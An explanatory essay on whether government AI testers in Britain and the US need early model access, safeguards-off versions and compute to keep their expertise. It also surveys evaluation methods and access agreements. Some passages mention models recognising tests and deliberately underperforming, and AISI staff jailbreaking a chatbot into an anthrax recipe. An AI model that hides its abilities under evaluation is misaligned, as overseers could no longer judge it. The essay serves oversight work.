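# Access to Unreleased Models and Compute as a Precondition for Government AI Expertise

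## Who tests frontier AI for governments, and what access means

About ten governments now run institutes to study the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of these models and largely decide who may try them before release, so government experts may have to judge systems they have never used. Some people who work on AI policy argue that experts in this position soon lose their competence. In their view, experts can rely on published papers and company briefings for a while, but to stay useful they need hands-on access, meaning the ability to run their own tests on a model, and enough computing power ("compute") to run those tests properly.

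This access can be uneven. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The US agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access weeks later, according to IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to spend more on AI testing. The agency's staff could read the British findings, but people disagree about whether that is enough.

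### The two institutes

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Beaumont (2025), then its director, tied the new name to "a clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review*. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory power. It tests leading models before and after launch, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, funds outside research, and gives away Inspect, its evaluation software. Its work covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, the manipulation of human behaviour, and whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

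The American counterpart also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department replaced it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave CAISI a mandate to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, compare American models with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors in foreign systems. By October 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of its testing record is under the name CAISI.

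CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science. Who directs it is less clear. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that the head of NIST took over as acting director in July 2026, after Fall had spent three months in the post. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), two former officials described a looser arrangement in which CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts, both from unnamed sources, do not quite match.

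The AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger than its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI has over 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. That would put CAISI at around thirty people, or a few more if the comparison included AISI's policy and operations teams. CAISI also has a much smaller budget. Transformer wrote that CAISI had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies was legally required to listen to it.

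Both institutes see models early because the developers have agreed to it voluntarily.

### What an evaluation involves

A dangerous capability evaluation is an experiment to find out whether a model can do a particular harmful thing, and how reliably.

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could break into a small company's network without human help. They start with somebody who has tested the security of real companies, because the task has to resemble a real intrusion. She uses virtual machines to build an imitation office network, with a receptionist's laptop, a web server and a payroll server, and cuts it off from the internet. She gives it the kinds of weaknesses real offices have: old software on the web server, a password that an administrator has used twice, and a backup program with more permissions than it needs. She also puts a random string of characters in a file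 on the payroll server, so that an intruder who can produce the string must have got in. A colleague then attempts the break-in by hand and needs four hours, which gives the evaluators a human baseline.

A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluators write a program, called a scaffold, that passes the model's commands to the laptop and sends back whatever the laptop displays. They tell the model that it controls the laptop and must find the string, and they allow it 300 commands. They run the test ten times because the model can behave differently on each attempt.

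Three of the ten runs end with the right string, a score of 30 per cent, but the logs show that five runs should be excluded. In one of the three successes, the model found a spare copy of the file that the builder had forgotten in a shared folder, so it never broke into the payroll server. In four of the seven failures, the model refused to attack the web server, which is evidence about its training to refuse but little evidence about its skill. The model made a real attempt in the other five runs and succeeded in two, or 40 per cent. Five runs are far too few to estimate the true success rate well, since the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to about 85 per cent. The evaluators delete the stray file, ask the developer for a copy of the model that does not refuse, and start again with many more runs.

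Real tests are longer, but the work is much the same. The New York Times described an AISI test in which the model had to attack a corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. IFP points out that evaluators have to try different scaffolds to find the most a model can do, then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. An outsider who sees only a low score therefore can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluators didn't know how to draw it out.

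### Why testers also work on standards

A technical standard is a document that specifies how to make, do or measure something, so that different people can do it the same way and compare results. Most standards are written by committees. At the International Organization for Standardization, for example, national standards bodies send experts from companies, universities and government to debate a draft until they reach broad agreement. Standards are usually voluntary, but a law or contract can make them binding.

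A standard for testing the invented break-in might specify how many runs an evaluator must do, which logs to keep, and whether a refusal counts as a failure. Someone who had never run such a test might well leave out the rule about refusals. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), described a similar gap in real tests to the Associated Press. Older methods checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight in the end, so they would pass an agent that had made a huge mistake along the way. He said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act.

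Other fields routinely combine testing with standard-setting. The Associated Press makes the comparison with cars: the US road safety agency crashes vehicles into walls, analyses what happens to the dummies, and then sets national standards. The US government has partly followed this approach for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asks the Commerce Department both to create evaluation methods and to develop international standards. IFP adds that some questions, such as how to design a secure government data centre or respond to an incident, call for shared rules more than for further testing.

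Still, no single team does both the testing and the standards work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as working with other NIST staff to "assist industry to develop voluntary standards". Much of NIST's other AI work takes place in its Information Technology Laboratory, which NIST (2026), in slides on its AI programmes, lists as a separate unit from CAISI. The separation is greater in Britain, where the national standards body is outside the ministry, although AISI's test results do feed into emerging international safety standards, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A standards expert, meaning anyone who drafts or reviews technical standards for AI, may therefore never use an unreleased model, even when working near the people who test them.

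### Four meanings of access

People who say that experts need "access" can mean at least four different things, and the invented break-in looks different under each of them.

An unreleased model is one that its developer has trained but not made generally available, whether or not a release is planned. Pre-deployment testing is the testing of a model by outsiders before its release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Early testing can provide a warning. If a model turns out to be good at breaking into payroll servers, the developer can strengthen its safeguards, and companies can fix their networks, before criminals have the same tool. It is much less clear that evaluators need those few weeks of early access to develop their own skill. CAISI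 assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, without early access, and its evaluators presumably still learned from the work.

**Safeguards.** Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often put filters around them. In a safeguards-off version, the developer has reduced or removed these protections so that testers can see what the model can do. Without such a version, the four refusals in the example would still hide its abilities. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with safeguards-off versions. Testers also need the ordinary version to find out how much effort it takes to get past the protections. The New York Times watched AISI's staff send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. The same team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

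**Depth.** With API access, testers send inputs to a model over a network and read its outputs, but cannot see its inner workings. Internal access covers some or all of the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the numbers it computes while it works), the training data and the design. API access is enough to run the invented break-in, but it gives evaluators little help if they suspect that the model recognised the office as a fake and held back on purpose. It is hard to tell from outside how deep AISI's access goes. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained, while AISI speaks of "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". These descriptions suggest quite different levels of insight, though both may be accurate if a company explains its general methods but withholds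 the details of any one model.

**Compute.** Running a test hundreds of times, with a longer limit on each run and several scaffolds to compare, costs much more than running it ten times. An institute that cannot afford this may report that a model lacks an ability that more testing would have revealed. Governments depend less on developers for compute than for the other three. A government can buy much of the compute it needs without a developer's consent, but only the developer can hand over an unreleased model or switch off its safeguards.

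An expert can have one kind of access without the others. An official who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify) on the day of its release can study its internals and remove its refusals, but gets it no earlier than anyone else. An official who gets a closed model a month early, through an API with every filter in place, can test it before release but can't examine its internals or remove its safeguards. So the claim that expertise lapses without access may be true for one of the four meanings of access and false for another. For example, regular work on public models might maintain an evaluator's skills but leave her unable to tell a minister anything about the model coming out next month.

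## Why expertise might lapse without practice

The case for giving government experts early access to models rests on three premises:

1. Judging a frontier model takes knowledge that people gain only by using such models.
2. That knowledge soon goes out of date.
3. Outsiders can use the newest models only if the developer agrees, and can test them properly only with enough compute.

If all three hold, an expert who lacks either access or compute will lose her competence.

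IFP's account of what evaluators do supports the first premise, since people probably learn to choose scaffolds and interpret a model's reasoning by doing it. How long they keep those skills without practice is a separate question, and some of the most useful evidence on it comes from nuclear weapons design and gravitational-wave physics.

People who accept the argument may be making a strong claim or a limited one. The strong claim is that an expert who can't use the newest models loses her expertise, so she can no longer judge frontier models at all and a minister should stop relying on her. The limited claim is that she is still an expert but doesn't know certain things, such as what the newest model can do or which scaffold makes it perform best.

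If the evaluator who built the imitation office network spent a year on other work, she would still know that she must cut the network off from the internet, that a model's refusal doesn't show that it lacks the skill, and that five runs are too few to prove much, but she wouldn't know whether 300 commands is still a sensible limit or whether the latest models would detect that nobody works in the office. The strong claim implies that these gaps make everything else she knows useless.

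The three premises don't quite support that conclusion. Once a developer puts a model on sale, anybody can practise on it, so an expert without early access usually works with models a few months old rather than with none. The strong claim follows only if practice on older models is nearly useless for judging the next one. By contrast, an expert who can't pay for enough compute gets little practice on any model.

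### What weapons designers could not write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If evaluators depend on it, reading someone else's test report will not replace doing the tests. Tacit knowledge is also easier to lose than written knowledge, because it disappears when the people who have it retire or get out of practice.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that even the expertise needed to build an atomic bomb could lapse. If design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, they wrote, the world would in an important sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. Engineers who wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

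Part of their evidence is the history of the first bomb. In *The Independent*, they recalled that the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected trouble in producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, but not in turning it into a weapon. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, that the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 18 physicists and 20 assistants, but that less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Some were there because the laboratory had also taken on the purification of plutonium, but many were working on practical problems the physicists had thought trivial, such as moulding high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

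MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. By the 1980s they had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they still thought a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the energy the explosion actually released. Experienced designers had a feel for which parts of a program to trust. One of them tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up because it kept changing. Interviewees estimated that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained.

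The United States paused its nuclear tests for three years from 1958. Older interviewees remembered that designers came to trust their programs more during the pause, especially after some senior colleagues had left. When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons. They could still calculate well, but had lost some of their sense of when to doubt the results.

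This evidence is suggestive but not very strong. The interviewees were describing events from thirty years earlier, and people who design weapons have a professional interest in saying that testing is indispensable. They might also have made the same mistake about ageing if the tests had continued, and found it sooner. Still, an evaluator who keeps working from old results could easily become overconfident in the same way. In 1993, when 22 leading figures from Los Alamos met to discuss the laboratory's future, one predicted that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, particularly their own designs, or would do so to please somebody in Washington.

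MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to exaggerate the loss. Anyone who started again would know that nuclear weapons could be built, could borrow skills from related work such as nuclear power or conventional explosives, and might get by with a cruder design. The second reason also applies well to AI. A person who has tested the security of real companies already has much of what the break-in test requires, even if she has never seen an unreleased model.

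The American laboratories also found substitutes for full tests. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, they continued underground experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, acquired some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and recruited and trained a new generation of weapons scientists. Their senior managers still maintained that the reliability of the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgement. Evaluators without early access can also use a substitute, the models that are already public, including open-weight models, which lag behind the best closed ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how much changes from one model to the next. A stored warhead ages slowly, and MacKenzie and Spinardi were thinking of a gap of perhaps two generations before the knowledge vanished, whereas the argument about AI concerns gaps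 of months.

### Learning a field by talking to its practitioners

The most direct challenge to the idea that experts have to use the models comes from Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He went to nearly all their conferences and talked physics with them over coffee and dinner. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he found that he could follow their technical arguments and sometimes hold his own in one.

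Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, define interactional expertise as fluency in the language of a field, which a person can acquire through long contact with those who practise it. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself. They make the bold claim that talk alone can give someone an understanding as good as the practitioners' own "when it comes to making technical judgements". They think science already depends on this, since peer reviewers judge experiments they could not have performed, and managers run projects whose components they could not build.

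On one view, a government adviser could learn to judge frontier models by spending years with people who test them, even if she never runs a test herself.

Collins and various colleagues tested the idea with imitation games, modelled on Turing's test for machines. A person without the practical skill pretends to have it, a real practitioner answers the same questions, and judges try to tell them apart. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a game he played himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and nine others read the answers from Collins and from another physicist in the field. Seven of the nine could not decide which was which, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

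The rules helped him somewhat. Nobody could ask for mathematics, and the organisers edited obvious signs of style out of the answers. In 2015, worried that his knowledge was fading, he took a more elaborate test with eight new questions. Markers gave each answer one to four points, so totals could range from 8 to 32. The average totals were as follows.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists |
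|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists marked Collins close to a real gravitational-wave physicist and well ahead of professional scientists who worked down the corridor from the specialists. Years of conversation counted for much more than general scientific training, even in a neighbouring subject. However, the groups were tiny, and Collins was the only person in the test with his kind of expertise.

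Other experiments, on easier material, support the same conclusion. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins and his colleagues reported that people well versed in a group's language passed for full members and others did not. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), working independently of the Cardiff group, asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they cross a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Other participants then judged the transcripts. The researchers concluded that people can pick up the relevant tacit knowledge by immersion in the group that has it. Crossing a street is very different from evaluating a frontier model, so this result supports the general idea but gives little indication of how widely it applies.

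A reviewer in American Scientist raised the more practical objection that Collins and Evans don't say how much interactional expertise is enough for, say, a political official who has to decide which experts to trust. Collins had about ten years of immersion. A civil servant who attends a quarterly briefing from an AI company acquires much less expertise, so it would be a mistake to cite Collins's results in defense of the briefing.

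### Why talk needs refreshing

Interactional expertise also lapses. Collins and Evans suggest that when someone learns a field only through its language, that language will fade or become distorted without regular contact with practitioners, though they say this idea still needs testing. Collins's second imitation game provides at least one detailed case, because by then he had cut back to about one meeting a year.

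One question was about which sources of noise a detector would escape if physicists built it underground. Collins gave most weight to the slight gravitational pull of moving air, as wind changes its density. That had been a good answer ten years earlier, but Collins had missed that physicists had since found the effect to be small and now worried about tiny ripples in the ground instead. When he marked the physicists' answers, he thought they were wrong, and he discovered his own mistake only after a good deal of enquiry.

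He says a short conversation would have corrected him on technical points like this. He found it much harder to recover his knowledge of the scientists themselves. In the first two days after a gravitational wave was detected in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from 45 scientists, and he knew only about 20 of them even roughly. He guesses he would have known 40 a few years earlier. Without that knowledge, he often couldn't tell how seriously to take a message. An AI adviser who loses touch with researchers would have the same trouble. She could look up a new test result in an afternoon, but it might take her years to learn which research teams tend to oversell their findings.

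An adviser who doesn't use the models needs continuing access to people who do. For an unreleased model, these are the developer's staff and the few outside testers it has let in. The adviser may well then depend on the company for conversation rather than for the model itself, and companies can be guarded about that too, even with AISI, according to The New York Times.

Conversation is also limited as a substitute for hands-on access because it can pass on only what somebody has already found out. If nobody outside the company has tested a model, the adviser can learn the company's view of it, perhaps in detail, but that is the view the government wants to check. Somebody on the government's side therefore has to be able to run the tests. This requires much less than giving every expert hands-on access, since one good team of testers could keep many advisers up to date.

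A minister has little chance of telling a current expert from a lapsed one by how their answers sound. The social scientists who marked Collins's test were in much the same position, and they gave everyone roughly the same score. The experts may not notice their own lapse either. Collins was sure he was right about the wind, and the weapons designers grew more confident during the years without tests.

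### How fast the knowledge dates

Collins's answer about the wind took a decade to become outdated. Knowledge of AI models probably becomes outdated faster, and one way to estimate how fast is by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

METR, a research organisation, measures the capability of AI agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives roughly four months.

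If the horizon doubles every four months, then *t* months after an expert last worked with the newest models, their successors can complete tasks 2^(*t*/4) times as long. This multiple depends heavily on the doubling time, as the table shows.

| Months since the expert last used a new model | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
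| 6 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 36 | 4,096 | 512 | 35 |

Suppose the best model an evaluator has used could complete the four-hour office break-in about half the time. On the four-month doubling trend, the best models a month later can handle a break-in of nearly five hours, and she has missed very little. After six months they can handle about eleven hours. Her old test is probably so easy by then that it no longer distinguishes strong models from each other, and she needs to build a harder one. After three years they can handle 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work for a person, and it is hard to say what a test of that length would look like.

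The three-year figure is only a rough illustration. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The models in this example pass 16 hours after eight months, so nearly all of the increase to 2,048 hours is extrapolation. The doubling time has also changed since 2019 and may change again.

A bigger problem is that the calculation measures models, not experts' knowledge, so a factor of 512 doesn't mean that the evaluator has only a 512th of the knowledge she needs. The statistics she uses to work out how many runs to do still work, as does her habit of checking the logs for a stray copy of the file. But her sense of how many commands a model needs may be out of date within months. Some of her knowledge could also fail suddenly, for instance if a new model learned to recognise her imitation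 network as a test. She can't tell from the doubling time which of these will happen, or when.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take evaluators who last worked with a new model one month, six months and three years ago, show them the same plan for testing a current model, and ask them to find the plan's flaws and predict the model's score. If the three-year group did no better than intelligent outsiders, that would support the strong claim. If they found most of the flaws but predicted the score badly, they would have kept their expertise and would mainly need someone to tell them what the latest models can do.

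## What the US and UK agreements promise

An adviser who doesn't run tests can stay current by talking to people who do, as long as those testers have new models to test and permission to talk. Their access and permission depend on what developers and governments have agreed. Several of the US agreements are unpublished. The UK has published more, but in vaguer language.

Before the evaluator who built the imitation office network can plan a test of a new model, she has to know when the model will arrive, whether the developer will have switched off its refusals, which colleagues may help her, and whom she may tell about the result. She would also want to know whether the developer can change these arrangements partway through.

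### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI, then still the US AI Safety Institute, test their models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says the institute would get access to "major new models" from each company "prior to and following their public release".

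A company could comply with that wording even if it handed over a model the evening before launch or decided that an update was too small to count as major. The full agreements may well be stricter. Access after release could still be useful if it included a version without safeguards, which the public cannot buy. The Congressional Research Service adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and that some frontier developers had not signed one.

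CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with those three companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

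NIST's announcement describes the new agreements but does not reproduce them. They cover evaluation before release, assessment after release, and other research. Staff from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. This could matter a good deal for expertise, because it gives some practice to people beyond CAISI's thirty or so staff.

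The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret material, such as details of how a weapon works, that they could never type into a commercial chatbot. But they can't discuss the results with anyone who lacks a security clearance, which probably includes most people who write AI standards.

NIST doesn't say whether the agreements require developers to supply versions of their models with safeguards turned off, or whether the companies have so far done so voluntarily. If it is voluntary, a developer could supply its next model with all its safeguards on.

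NIST also left out who owns the results, whether CAISI may publish them, how many days' notice CAISI gets, and how a company can leave. The publication terms matter more now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in November 2026. Without seeing the agreements, outsiders can't tell whether a contract prevents publication or officials chose to stop.

Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department's page about the deals was gone six days after the announcement. The link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's website. The reason for the removal was unclear, and spokespeople for the department and the White House did not immediately reply to Reuters. Removing the page doesn't end the agreements, but the public has little besides the announcement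 when the agreements themselves are unpublished.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate route for developers to offer models to the government. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3 contains nearly everything about access.

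Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to lead the work. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA defends civilian ones. All three had 60 days to do two things.

They had to develop a classified set of tests to measure how good AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefence. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the defence department.

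Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training models on the questions, but it also means most experts can't check whether the questions are good or the threshold is sensible. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", at officials' discretion.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls it significant that an intelligence agency now leads the evaluation of commercial AI. The choice also affects who gets to practise evaluating models. The three lead agencies must consult the director of NIST when they design the system, but the NSA's director does not have to consult him about a particular model. The order does not mention CAISI.

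The agencies' other task was to design a voluntary framework for access. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners, which might include companies that run power grids or banks.

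The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer who gives the government two days is still within the terms. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gives a model to the government on 1 September, to the partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December, the government gets it 30 days before the partners and 91 days before an expert who must wait for the public release.

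On the four-month doubling trend, the tasks the best models can complete get about a fifth longer in 30 days and about two-thirds longer in 91. An expert who waits for the public release therefore falls only somewhat behind. Thirty days of early access seems more useful for warning people about a particular model than for keeping evaluators competent.

An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government 90 days of access to frontier models. Trump abandoned that draft in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and the final version cut the window to 30 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that 90 days would delay their products. The shorter window leaves evaluators less time to build new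 tests when existing ones are no longer adequate for a model.

Of the four kinds of access an expert might need, the order deals mainly with early access. It doesn't mention internal access or versions with safeguards off. It also sets aside no compute or money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agencies must rely on existing funds and that their resources for jobs like the benchmark are unclear. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, permitted use and nondisclosure. Depending on how officials write those rules, a tester might be free to tell an adviser everything or nothing.

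The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be very good at designing pathogens and still fall outside the definition if its hacking ability were mediocre.

Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Trump may have given up little by including this clause because, according to Just Security, he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new law. The clause also applies only to its own section, and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers untouched, so the government could still restrict a model on different grounds, as it did within weeks. Under a further clause, the order gives nobody rights they can enforce in court, so a developer can't rely on it to sue an official who breaks the confidentiality rules. The order also gives the government no means of making a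 developer hand over a model.

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on national security that, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs the security agencies to make the best frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals". These officials should gain plenty of experience using the models, which is different from testing them. A NIST employee drafting a standard may not count as a national security professional.

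### The framework that the White House kept private

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites a White House official as saying that the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August, officials went through it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same day that the administration had no plans to publish it.

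The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, with no clear definition of the last two. If this is right, the framework is broader than the order because a national security risk could include biological weapons, but narrower because it leaves out open-weight models.

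When the agreements leave these models out, evaluators lose early warning more than practice, since they can still work on the models after release. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) points out that the models Washington worries about most include open-weight models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies seem unlikely to have volunteered for an American review anyway.

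Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Evaluators then test nearly the same model that customers will get, but the developer has less time to fix any problems they find, and officials may never see a model that the company uses only internally. Under its agreements, CAISI has at least sometimes gone further and evaluated models that remain unreleased.

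During the review, the models would be in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios doesn't make clear whose employees. Nolan takes it to mean the company's own staff, which would be a striking concession, because companies use their models internally before release. If the restriction applies to government staff, or to both groups, it limits how many public servants can learn from each new model.

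Officials from across the administration would carry out the reviews, with no single agency in charge. This might spread experience widely, or it might give many people a brief look at a model without giving anyone enough time to become good at testing models.

Companies that were not at the meeting may volunteer for a review whose rules they haven't seen. Nolan reports that smaller companies and makers of open models worry that customers will prefer products that look "government-approved", and that some don't know whether they could submit a model.

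### What companies have promised Britain

Companies made their first broad promise to support government testing in Britain at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to the British government's summary, the companies present would support independent evaluation and testing of their next models. They did not commit to a date, a particular tester, or a version without safeguards. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) write that one of those companies, Google DeepMind, where both work, has partnered with AISI since the institute began, to test the company's most capable models.

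The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent ministry, later signed memoranda of understanding with three developers. A memorandum of understanding states in writing what two parties intend to do, usually without legal force. All three memoranda are public and short.

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025), the two sides agree to continue a research collaboration, through AISI, on AI capabilities and security risks. The memorandum doesn't promise AISI access to any model, before or after release. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is even more tentative. It lists things that the collaboration "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

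The December agreement with Google DeepMind goes furthest. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange more technical information, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The memorandum is the only one of the three agreements with a fixed term. It lasts 36 months, so it should run until about the end of 2028.

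Much depends on what the memorandum means by "priority" and "technical access." Priority could mean access a month before release, or only a place ahead of other customers on launch day. Technical access could mean an ordinary API or a look at the model's activations. The memorandum has no terms on safeguards, publishing test results, or leaving early.

All three memoranda state that they are "voluntary, not legally binding". AISI therefore can't sue a company for failing to provide a model, and a company can withdraw without breaking a contract. The memoranda also state that they don't affect any binding agreements, so the parties can have a separate contract, for instance on confidentiality.

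On the same day, AISI and Google DeepMind announced another memorandum, this one about research. Isaac and Larter describe it as covering access to the company's proprietary models, data and ideas. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions shared data and ideas, but not models. The two sides may have summarised the same text differently. Both mention joint publications, which is the closest any of these accounts comes to a term on publishing.

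A government can get access to a model even when its agreement with the developer doesn't promise it. Anthropic's memorandum has no terms on early testing or publication, but AISI tested Mythos and released its findings. Microsoft also entered a partnership with AISI in May 2026, the same month it signed with CAISI.

The memoranda cover business between the companies and the state as well as access. Google DeepMind will explore a "Gemini for Government" product for British departments, and OpenAI may help to build data centres and other infrastructure. Under the DSIT memorandum with Google DeepMind, taking part will not help or hurt the company when it competes for contracts. Still, a ministry that hopes for investment from a company might be slow to complain when the company holds back a model.

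AISI could in principle also learn about American models from CAISI. The two governments agreed in 2024 that their institutes would share information and exchange staff, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology also includes talent exchange between the institutes. But a British evaluator working in Washington can bring back to AISI only what the developers' confidentiality terms allow. The unpublished American framework could restrict her further, and Axios reports that it is unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner.

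### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same month to match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Neither promise was an agreement with the US or UK institute.

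An evaluator embedded in a company could learn far more than someone with a month of API access, because she could ask engineers why the model behaves as it does. But if companies choose evaluators from private organisations rather than government, governments will have better-informed people to consult without necessarily gaining expertise of their own.

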